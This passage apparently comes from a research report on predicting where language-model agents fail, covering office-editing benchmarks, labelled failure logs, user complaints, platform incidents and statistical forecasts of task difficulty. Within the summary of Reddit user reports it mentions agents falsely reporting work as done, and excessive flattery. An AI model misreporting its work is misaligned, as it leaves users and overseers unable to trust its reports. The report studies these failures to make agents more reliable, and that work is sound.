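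In September 2026, the products WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex passed 86%, 58% and 84% of the easy tasks, which were small edits to one file. They passed 53%, 50% and 63% of the medium tasks, where a change often affected other content. None passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document.

The zeros probably understate the quality of the work, because one missed requirement fails a task, and the products' average partial scores on the hard tasks were between 44 and 51 out of 100. The 50 tasks reuse only four sets of source material. Nobody has compared the automatic verdicts with human judgments, and in one medium task the checker rejected a chart value because it was more precise than the rounded reference.

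Individual failures are easier to interpret. Codex, whose records list GPT-6 Sol as the model, made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them, and in each of those a hidden worksheet had become visible. In a medium task, WorkBuddy apparently replaced a formula for an average with its current value, so the number was right but would no longer update with the data. In another, it correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules. This resembles the way conditions weakened in handoffs.

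For the first two of these failures, a more useful warning sign would be how much of a file lies outside the visible text, for example in formulas, hidden sheets and links between files. The length and repetitiveness of the visible text would not have predicted either failure. The file format can also cause trouble, even when an edit looks correct. A Word document is a compressed folder of XML files, and *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked the folder, edited the XML and packed it again. In the process, a software library could rename labels that other parts of the document still used. Word then either failed to open the file or discarded the changes without warning.

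## Logs of agent failures

The tests described so far measure steps that researchers picked because they expected trouble. For failure logs, researchers instead collect runs that went wrong for any reason and try to establish the cause of each one. If long copies, exact counts and latest-value lookups often make agents fail in ordinary work, the logs should contain many such failures. They may well contain many, but the published labels are too coarse to confirm it. In the best-documented collection, at least a third of the failures have causes that the structure of a step could not have predicted.

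### From a failed run to a label

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, describe how they labelled 170 failed runs. The runs came from four sources:

- τ-bench, a simulated online shop where one agent handles orders, returns and exchanges under a written policy (39 runs, all from GPT-4o, which failed 39 of 115 tasks);
- Flash, a team of agents that follows troubleshooting guides to diagnose recurring faults in cloud services (42 runs);
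- Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents that browses the web, opens files and runs code (44 runs);
- two earlier collections of failed runs, MAST and Who&When (45 runs).

The annotators used open coding, starting without a list of categories. They read each run step by step. Wherever the agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, they noted the step number, a short description and the reason. They reused earlier descriptions where these fitted and gradually merged them into categories. When further runs produced no new kinds of failure, they stopped changing the definitions and applied them to the 45 runs from the earlier collections.

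A run can contain many mistakes, and the agent repairs some of them. The annotators therefore also picked one critical failure per run, the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent didn't recover. If an agent opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one, that mistake isn't critical. Singling out one failure matters most in long runs. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, almost seven each, while the 39 τ-bench runs contained 52, about 1.3 each.

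Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs to check that they understood the categories in the same way. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, shows why this matters. If two graders agree on 90 of 100 items but each passes 90 of them, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. The three pairs of annotators in AgentRx reached 0.87, 0.90 and 0.93. People can evidently apply these categories consistently, though that doesn't make the categories the right ones for testing a theory.

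The labelling took 62.5 hours, about 22 minutes per run, which explains why most collections are small or labelled by a language model.

### Critical failures in AgentRx

The table gives the percentage of runs from each source with each kind of critical failure. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of runs. (The published figures account for 169 of the 170.)

| Critical failure | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier collections | Runs |
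|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 52 |
| Departed from instructions or plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 41 |
| Lacked information about the request | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Invented, altered or left out information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17 |
| Misunderstood the request | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 13 |
| Hit a safety rule or access limit | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 | 10 |
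| Hit a system fault | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1 |

The mix of failure causes varies greatly with the setting. Missing information caused a third of the failures in the simulated shop and none in Magentic-One, where safety rules and access limits caused a fifth. The totals therefore depend on how many runs the researchers took from each source.

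Misreading a tool's output is the largest category overall and probably the most relevant to structural forecasts. In one example, an agent acting as a shop assistant looked up a product and told the customer that there were 11 T-shirt options, but the tool output it had just received showed a different number. The agent had miscounted a short list of distinct items, which a reader couldn't tell from a label like "misread a tool's output". Nobody has published how many of the other 51 failures in this category were counting or lookup errors and how many were of another kind, such as misunderstanding an error message.

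### Other collections of failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents. Six experts derived the list from about 150 runs, whose records averaged more than 15,000 lines. Three of them then labelled small batches of runs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model applied the finished list to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at a kappa of 0.77.

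Cemri and colleagues group five kinds of failure as problems of system design: repeating steps (15.7% of the failures), not recognizing that a task was complete (12.4%), disobeying task instructions (11.8%), losing context (2.8%) and disobeying roles (1.5%). For example, in one framework that simulates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, with no change to the model.

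MAST percentages should be cited with a date. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), specification accounted for 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.9% and verification for 21.3% in a version based on just over 200 runs. *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed between versions.

The choice of categories also changes which problem appears most common. Barke and colleagues ran their automatic labelling tool, AgentRx, on 1,022 of the MAST runs and found that the most common cause of failure was departing from instructions or the plan. In MAST's own labels, the most common failure is repeated steps. AgentRx has no category for repeated steps because repetition is usually a symptom of a failure rather than its cause.

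Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, make the same criticism of MAST. They studied ten workflows built on Dify and Coze, two platforms where people assemble agents from ready-made blocks with little programming. They ran 1,387 test inputs, of which 293 failed, and added 14 failures that users had shared. The most frequent causes were limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly written prompts. The main layout problems were missing checks on a block's input and badly ordered blocks. Faults in the platform itself were the least common type of cause.

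More than half of the failures began in blocks that call a language model, and very few began in blocks of ordinary code. This fits the idea that code is safer for mechanical steps, but the study doesn't report how many blocks of each kind there were, so there may simply have been few code blocks. In 32% of cases, the failure became visible in a different block from the one where it began. In more than 10% of cases, the two blocks were separated by over 40% of the workflow's length.

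In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error they could find in 148 agent runs, which covered web research with o3-mini and software repair with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four annotators found 841 errors, and 353 of them (42%) were badly formatted output or failures to follow an instruction. The researchers had added rules to the software runs to provoke errors, such as limits on output length, which probably raised that share. These two types belong to a broader group, errors in producing output, and about 44% of the errors in that group had little effect on the result.

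AgentRx takes 35 of its 170 runs from MAST and 54 from Who&When, so any agreement between these studies partly reflects their shared runs. Most of the models in these collections are also old. For example, the runs in MAST came mainly from GPT-4o and other models of its generation.

### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of agents behaving in ways their users hadn't expected. A language model found 6,623 such accounts in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. When checked against human labels, the categories it assigned were rarely wrong, but it missed about a third of the cases.

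The largest categories of failure were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from an agreed plan (11.5%), falsely reporting work as done (10.3%) and using far more resources than the task needed (9.1%). Stopping too early made up 4.5%. In one of the false reports, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one. Someone forecasting from the structure of the task would expect this kind of omission with a long list.

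These figures provide little evidence about task structure, because the researchers excluded failures that only showed a lack of ability. They would have excluded a wrong count unless the agent had also, for instance, claimed to have checked it.

A category's share of the Reddit accounts doesn't estimate how often that failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced each failure. Between 14 and 17 people judged each category. The ranking of categories by how commonly these users had experienced them had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03). For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery or apology, which made up 1.3% of the Reddit accounts. Nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure of their own before seeing the scenarios.

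The failures people rated most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. A log built from complaints will therefore tend to miss silent errors, such as a missing invoice. Most errors in the copying and counting tests were of this kind.

### Incidents on a live platform

Records from commercial systems are rarer. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 production incidents, covering runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) give a fuller account of 147 incidents on their own platform, which uses agents to write, test and repair software.

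In one incident, an agent assigned to verify other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so safeguards that counted errors could not stop it, and a person eventually ended the run. Shaikh and colleagues found that agents failed more often in this way, through successful actions that no longer changed anything, than through errors.

In 12 other incidents, the platform's own checks blocked correct work. One final check tested whether finished services would answer a request, but it didn't send the login details they required, so the services correctly refused it. The agents were then told to repair a fault that didn't exist, and they repeated the same loop six times in about an hour. In another case, the platform had confined an agent to the wrong set of files, and the agent spent 107 turns without an accepted edit.

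An annotator using MAST would probably label both the 54 calls and the six loops as repeated steps. A model losing track of what it has done might cause such repetition, or a faulty check that no edit can satisfy might. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and similarly concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

Shaikh and colleagues decline to sort their 147 incidents into categories, because the people who diagnosed the incidents would have had to assign the labels afterwards, and the percentages would have reflected their labelling habits more than the system. The same caution would apply to most percentages in this field. Shaikh and colleagues also list some of their own diagnoses that later measurements disproved.

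### Matching log categories to structural predictions

The table pairs categories from the logs with the structural difficulties described in earlier sections. The pairing is an inference from the published definitions, and none of the log studies proposes it. Shares from different collections aren't comparable, because AgentRx counts one critical failure per run, MAST and TRAIL count every failure they label, and the Reddit study counts complaints.

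| Log category | Collection and share | Structural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tool call | AgentRx, under 1% | Copying, if a garbled copy made the call invalid |
| Invented, altered or left out information | AgentRx, 10% | Copying, if a value changed or dropped out |
| Misread a tool's output | AgentRx, 31% | Counting, lookup or aggregation, in some cases |
| Lost context | MAST, 2.8% | Lookup and state tracking |
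| Repeated steps | MAST, 15.7% | State tracking, if the agent lost track of its own work |
| Unrecognized completion | MAST, 12.4% | State tracking, under the same condition |
| Ran on without progress | Reddit, 15.4% | State tracking, under the same condition |
| Falsely reported work as done | Reddit, 10.3% | Copying or splitting a long list, in some cases |
| Departed from instructions or plan | AgentRx, 24% | Lookup, if the agent missed one rule among many |
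| Badly formatted output or ignored instruction | TRAIL, 42% | Mostly none |
| Misunderstood or incomplete request | AgentRx, 20% | None |
| Missing tool, blocked access or system fault | AgentRx, 14% | None |
| Skipped or faulty checks | MAST, part of the 21.3% for verification in an earlier version | None |
| Stopped too early | Reddit, 4.5% | None |

AgentRx contains only one invalid tool call, but this is not evidence that agents copy well, because a call counts as invalid only if its format is wrong or an argument is missing. If an agent swaps two digits in an invoice reference, the format is still right and the tool accepts it. Under Barke and colleagues' definitions, that mistake counts as altered information, and so does leaving out an invoice. Most of the damage in the simulated editing tests would also belong in that category.

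Even the label "lost context", apparently the closest match to a failed lookup, is ambiguous. An agent in TRAIL was told to print no more than 500 characters but printed a tool's entire output. The annotators called this a failure to handle context, but it could equally be a failure to follow an instruction, which is a separate category in the same study.

The AgentRx figures give a rough upper limit on the share of failures that task structure could explain. In 58 of the 170 runs, or 34%, the critical failure was a misunderstood or incomplete request, a missing tool, blocked access or a system fault. No feature such as length or repetition would have predicted these. Another 41 runs departed from instructions or a plan, which might sometimes be a failed lookup. Another 70 runs, or 41%, fell into the three categories with the most plausible structural counterparts. So between almost none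 and about two thirds of these failures could have structural causes. That range is too wide to confirm or refute any of the theories, but even at the upper end, a perfect forecast from structure would miss about a third of the failures in this collection.

### Failures without a count of successes

None of these collections labels steps by input length, amount of repetition or the number of changing values the model had to track. Without such labels, nobody can check whether longer or more repetitive steps failed more often.

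The logs also don't record how many times the agent attempted each kind of subtask. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 short lookups with a 1% failure rate and 20 long copies with a 20% failure rate. Its log will contain about ten failed lookups and four failed copies, so lookups will appear to be the bigger problem, although each copy is 20 times as likely to fail. A forecast needs the failure rate for each kind of step, which can't be calculated from a list of failures alone.

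A few studies report enough to calculate failure rates. In TRAIL, 575 of the 1,987 recorded operations (29%) contained at least one error, but TRAIL doesn't group the operations by structure. Ma and colleagues report that their program-repair workflow failed on 62 of 100 inputs and their code-generation workflow on 21 of 163, but these results are for whole jobs, and the two workflows had different test sets.

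*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) shows how misleading failed runs can be when they aren't compared with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, steps were repeated in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so a repeated step is a weak sign of failure. Incorrect verification is a much better sign, since it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. This difference can't be seen in the failed runs alone, where the two problems are almost equally common.

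Developers' precautions also distort the logs. If a team knows that its agent can't count 300 receipts, it will usually count them with a database query, so the log will contain few counting errors. The theory may then appear wrong even if it correctly predicts that the model would be unreliable at counting. In other cases, an agent uses the model for work that a tool could do. One Reddit user watched an agent make a separate model call for each of 50 items when a dictionary lookup would have been enough.

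This literature comes closest to predicting failures from structure when it studies teams of agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system's most likely MAST failures can be predicted from its specification. For example, a chain of agents may produce false confidence because no later agent checks the evidence it receives. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that some MAST failures, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Both points are about how information passes between agents, so they don't help predict whether one agent will copy a list correctly.

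### Disagreement over the decisive step

To test a forecast based on task structure against a log, we need to know which step caused the failure. Finding that step is called failure attribution, and the standard test for it is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed them in the other 58.

*RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition that Who&When uses, in which the root cause of a failed run is its earliest decisive error. A step is a decisive error if the run succeeds when its action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it stays the same, and the agents continue from there.

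The definition is clear but hard to apply to agents that behave differently each time. Suppose a run restarted from an early step succeeds 40% of the time, no matter what is changed at that step. Correcting a harmless step will then appear to fix the run 40% of the time. Repeating each restart many times would solve this, but it would take a lot of compute.

Jin and colleagues used 182 of the runs to compare methods of finding the root cause. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method picked the same step as the human annotators.

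| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Human-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole run at once | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

ReCast, a small network trained on a language model's internal states as the model reads the run, did best but was still wrong more often than right. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 77.8% on the algorithm-built teams with a method that converts each run into a graph before a model judges it. On the human-designed teams, the method's best result was 34.5%, about the same as ReCast's.

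ReCast reached 84% and 91% on two newer collections, but it had trained on other runs from the same collections. It may have learned what root causes look like in those collections more than how to find them in general. A company's own agents would be closer to the harder case, where ReCast has not trained on similar runs, unless the company had already labelled many of their failures.

On AgentRx, GPT-5 found the critical step more often in short runs than in long ones. Given only the run and the list of failure categories, it found the step in 80% of the Flash runs, which typically have three steps, but in 30% of the τ-bench runs and 33% of the Magentic-One runs, which typically have more than 30 steps. Barke and colleagues' tool writes explicit checks, such as recounting T-shirts, and gives the model a list of those that failed. This raised accuracy on τ-bench from 30% to 43%, but the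 tool still named the right category in fewer than half of the τ-bench and Magentic-One runs.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Bi and colleagues point out that Who&When typically marks the first possible mistake, which a capable agent may later repair. In one case that Barke and colleagues found, the annotators had blamed an early step, but the agents recovered by switching from a web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, when one of the agents invented a file path. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models used to judge failures also disagreed with one another about the same runs.

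Rerunning a workflow makes it easier to find the block that caused a failure. Ma and colleagues had a model list suspicious blocks, then replaced the output of each with a corrected version and ran the workflow again. This found the right block in 65.8% of cases, compared with 46.3% without the reruns. Their automatic repairs succeeded in 66.8% of cases when they used information about both where and why the workflow failed, and in 16.3% when they used neither.

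Checking copying and counting doesn't require a judge, because the full record of a run contains both the data the model received and what it wrote. For the expense agent, a script could compare every invoice reference in a tool call with the source, in successful runs as well as failed ones, and record how long the list was and how much of it repeated. After a few months, the company would have failure rates for each kind of step at each list length, which none of the published logs provide.

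## Forecasts fitted to past results

Unlike failure logs, the results published by some benchmarks show which tasks each agent passed as well as which it failed. A statistical predictor can learn from these results what hard tasks have in common, without any theory of transformers. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor for coding agents in *Agent Psychometrics*. When comparing a passed attempt with a failed one, on tasks outside its training data, it gave the passed attempt the higher chance of success 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

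### Ability, difficulty and AUC

The predictor uses item response theory (IRT), a method from the design of exams such as the SAT. IRT gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and estimates both from the record of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that test-taker $i$ gets question $j$ right is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

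The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one point higher and 88% when it is two points higher.

For agents, Ge and colleagues add an ability rating for the language model to one for the harness. They rate Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.33. In GSO, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster, they rate the average task's difficulty at 2.91, excluding tasks that no agent solved. With a harness rated zero, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 60% chance of solving a task of that difficulty. With the harness SWE-agent, rated −0.71, the chance is 43%.

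The usual score for these forecasts is the AUC (area under the curve). If every run that passed is paired with every run that failed, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the passed run had the higher forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave chances of 90% and 50% to two runs that later passed, and 60% and 20% to two that failed. The passed run had the higher forecast in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all four forecasts would leave the AUC at 0.75, because it measures discrimination (how well the forecasts rank passes above failures) but not calibration (how well the percentages match actual pass rates).

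The Rasch model gives each agent a single ability score, so it predicts that an agent that is better at one task is better at all of them. That is false for some of the steps discussed earlier. In Dai and Fan's tests with reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted more identical items than GPT-5.2 but tracked far fewer swaps. The formula can't give Claude the higher chance of counting 300 items correctly and also give GPT-5.2 the higher chance of following 100 swaps.

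### New coding tasks

Ge and colleagues forecast results on a task that no agent has tried by estimating its difficulty from its features. They first fit agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties to the known tasks, then fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the features. Claude Opus 4.6 rates some of the features, such as how much specialist knowledge a task needs or how hard the result is to verify. GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates properties such as its size. The predictor can also use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the task's text.

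| Benchmark | Type of task | AUC from the agent's average alone | AUC with task features | AUC if the task's results are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in Python projects | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software repairs | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | Making programs faster | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at the command line | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

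An agent's average is the same for every task, so it can't help anyone decide which of that agent's tasks to check. It still scores well above 0.5 because the data mix strong and weak agents. A company that uses only one agent gains nothing from this part of the score.

Much of the improvement also depends on information a company rarely has in advance. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the task description and the code gave an AUC of 0.797. Adding the tests that grade the work raised it to 0.833, and adding a reference solution raised it to 0.845. On GSO, the description and the code gave 0.713, no better than the agent's average, and most of the later gain came from adding the solution. For Terminal-Bench, the rating prompt also included the designers' difficulty label (easy, medium or hard).

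Ge and colleagues report how much each source of information contributed but not the weight of each feature, so it's unclear whether, for example, code size mattered more than the need for specialist knowledge.

Forecasts were less accurate for benchmarks that weren't in the data, with a best AUC of 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. The method also can't forecast for a language model or harness without past results. If an agent is a new combination of a known model and a known harness, the method can estimate its ability before any trial runs. The average error of these estimates on SWE-bench Verified was 0.79 points, which could turn a true chance of 50% into a forecast of 69%. Without such an estimate, reaching the same accuracy took trial runs on about ten randomly chosen tasks.

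### Rating tasks by the abilities they need

Difficulties fitted this way depend on which agents took the test, so they can go out of date as models change. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025; not the RASP-L team) instead rate every question on 18 fixed scales. Sixteen cover either areas of knowledge or abilities such as logical reasoning. The other two measure how unusual a question is (atypicality) and how much work it contains (volume). Roughly, a question is at level $l$ on a scale if a group of $10^l$ people would almost certainly include someone able to answer it.

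The ADeLe collection contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which GPT-4o rated on 18 scales. Each question also has a score for unguessability, which is low for multiple-choice questions. Fifteen language models answered the questions, and for each model a random forest (an average of many decision trees) learned to predict success from a question's 19 scores.

The scales can also measure a model's ability, which is the level at which it gets half the questions right. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues report that a small DeepSeek reasoning model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. The model got 90.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test whose typical questions need only level 2, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where typical questions are at about level 4 or 5 on some scales.

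The table compares AUCs for several predictors, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | New questions | New types of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Ratings without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

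An AUC of 0.84 is more impressive here than for SWE-bench Verified, because each language model has its own predictor. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would give an AUC of 0.5. But ADeLe consists mostly of exam-style questions, which are much simpler than agent tasks. Its forecasts on new benchmarks were also less accurate for reasoning models. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

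### Adding structural features

The ADeLe results give some idea of how much structural features, such as volume, add to a fitted forecast. A question that requires ten simple additions to be right has a higher volume than a question with one, although each addition is just as easy. Removing volume, atypicality and unguessability together lowered the AUC by only 0.012 on new questions and new types of task, and by 0.016 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues did not report the effect of removing volume alone.

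Structure may still matter for agents despite this small effect. Other ratings, such as the one for attention and scanning, probably overlap with volume. Exam questions rarely contain hundreds of similar records, and none of the ratings measures how many earlier rates could be confused with the latest one or how much of a list repeats. Most of the scales are based on what people find hard. Copying 300 mostly identical amounts takes no special ability, so it would probably get low ratings on everything except volume, and the predictor might well forecast success.

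The coding predictor also has some features of this kind, including the size of the code and how widely a fix is spread across it. Adding all the ratings of the code to those of the task description raised the AUC by 0.003 to 0.017. Laban and colleagues' labels for editing operations, such as splitting and merging, are closer to the steps of the expense job. They correlated weakly with past scores, which doesn't show how well they would predict scores on new edits.

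### Familiar answers

An older explanation attributes failures more to what a model has seen in training. McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a model's behaviour depends on its training task, training text and architecture. Since the main training task is predicting the next word, they expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer.

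*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a forecast based on the structure of the task would miss this difference. In the expense job, the same tendency might lead an agent to replace a supplier's unusual name with a more common spelling.

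OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than earlier models on many of the same tests but still showed the same pattern, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The size of the effect has probably changed since then.

However, familiarity doesn't explain the copying results, and neither familiarity nor structure is enough on its own to predict reliability. Guo and colleagues found that models copied a long run of b's less reliably than a random string, even though the run of b's is far more predictable.

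### The size of a calculation

Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, linked failures to the size of a task's computation graph, in which each intermediate result is a point with links from the values used to calculate it. To multiply 7 by 49 by hand, for example, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then calculates 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Longer numbers produce larger graphs, with more places to make a mistake.

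Models can now handle much larger calculations, particularly with written reasoning, as GPT-5 did on the running-sum task. Graph size can still help compare smaller and larger versions of the same task, but it's a poor guide across different tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 kept a running total correct through hundreds of changes but lost count of identical items before reaching 100, even though counting them takes fewer and simpler additions. Copying requires no calculation, but models still make mistakes when copying repetitive lists. The graph represents how a model combines values, but not how it finds them in the text or keeps its place.

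### Agents' forecasts of their own success

The simplest way to forecast success is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. This requires no past results, but agents tend to be overconfident.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success. Most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would pass. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Only some models became less overconfident after seeing their own failures. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from the estimates.

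Agents can be overconfident even after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77% when it was 22%. Adversarial prompting, which tells an agent to look for faults, reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the Princeton evaluation by Rabanser and colleagues, reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models. Discrimination, which matters more for choosing which tasks to check, showed different trends on different benchmarks and in some cases got worse.

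The Princeton evaluation also found that rewording an instruction could affect an agent's performance, and that some models were much more sensitive to this than others. A structural forecast would usually be the same for both wordings, so it would miss this source of failure. Most agents handled technical faults well. Larger models were often less consistent between runs than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do a task.

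### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Data needed | What it forecasts | For a new model | For longer inputs | Does it explain the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of task structure | A precise description of the step | A single step | The same forecast for all standard transformers | More risk, but no specific limit | Yes, if the theory applies |
| IRT with task features | Results of many agents on similar tasks | A whole task | Needs past results for the model and the harness | Not tested separately | No, it gives a difficulty |
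| ADeLe | One model's answers to many rated questions | A single question | Needs the new model's answers | Only through ratings such as volume | Partly, by showing which ability is too low |
| Familiarity | An estimate of how likely the right answer is as text | A single answer | The same pattern in o1, but a smaller effect | No forecast | Partly |
| Computation graph | A method for solving the task | A single step | Somebody has to measure the limit again | More risk | Partly |
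| Self-prediction | None | Either a step or a whole task | Available immediately | Not tested separately | Not reliably |

A fitted forecast is particularly risky for inputs longer than those in its data. A random forest, for example, can't extend a trend beyond the data it was trained on, so if the longest list in that data has 100 entries, its forecast for 500 entries is the same as for 100.

A formula in which difficulty rises steadily with length can extend a trend, but results on short inputs may not show one. In Dai and Fan's counting test, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% as the list grew by about a tenth. In the Rasch model, that is a rise in difficulty of about 2.8 points. If difficulty rises with the logarithm of the length, it would be about 20 points lower at half the length, and the model would almost never fail there. A company that had tried only such short lists would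 have hardly any failures to learn from. It could still use theory to predict that a limit is likely, but not the length at which it occurs.

The fitted methods need fresh results for each new model. Measurements that take little effort, such as counting capacity or a two-edit test, can only partly replace those results.

The coding predictor forecasts whole tasks because benchmarks record results for whole tasks. The same mathematics would work for single steps if a company recorded every attempt, along with the length of the input and the amount of repetition. It could then estimate a step's difficulty as

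$$\beta = b_0 + b_1 \ln(\text{length}) + b_2\,(\text{share of the input that repeats}),$$

where the records determine the three numbers $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Theory would suggest which features to include, such as the number of earlier rates for the same supplier when the step is to find the latest one. The company would still have to work out separately what kind of error to expect, because the formula gives only a chance of success.

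## Deciding where to use a tool or a check

Whether a step needs a check depends on the loss a failure would cause and the cost of the check, as well as the chance of failure. Suppose the expense agent fails at a step with probability $p$, a check catches a share $d$ of those failures, and each catch prevents a loss $L$. The check then saves $pdL$ per run on average, and is worth running if that exceeds its cost $c$. With a 3% chance of failure, 90% detection, a loss of 200 and a cost of 1, the check saves $0.03 \times 0.9 \times 200 = 5.4$ per run, so it is well worth running.

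### False alarms and break-even points

Checks also flag correct work. If a check flags a share $f$ of correct outputs and each false alarm costs $a$ to investigate, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,a.$$

With $f = 5\%$ and $a = 10$, false alarms add about 0.5 to the cost, which is still far below 5.4. But in 100 runs, the check would flag about 2.7 real failures and 4.9 correct outputs, so nearly two alarms in three would now be false. A clerk who notices this may stop reading the alarms, and then $d$ falls too.

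The same condition gives the failure rate at which the check breaks even:

$$p^* = \frac{c + fa}{dL + fa}.$$

Here the threshold is 0.83%. Even a rough forecast can be enough to decide, because the forecaster only needs to know that the step fails more often than that, not whether it fails 3% or 6% of the time.

Some checks need no forecast. A script that compares 40 copied references with the source might cost 0.01 and never raise a false alarm. With the same loss and detection rate, it pays for itself if the copy fails at least once in 18,000 runs, so the company may as well run it every time. Forecasts matter more when a check is expensive, such as when a person has to read a whole ledger.

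The detection rate $d$ depends on the kind of error. In DELEGATE-52, the stronger models' errors were mostly altered or invented content. A line count might catch 25% of these errors, and a script that compares every amount might catch close to 100%.

Unlike a check, a tool lowers the failure rate of the step itself. If the step fails with probability $q$ when the agent uses the tool, the tool is worth using when $(p-q)L$ exceeds its extra cost. The rate $q$ isn't zero, since the agent can write the wrong query or give the tool the wrong data.

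### What running code adds

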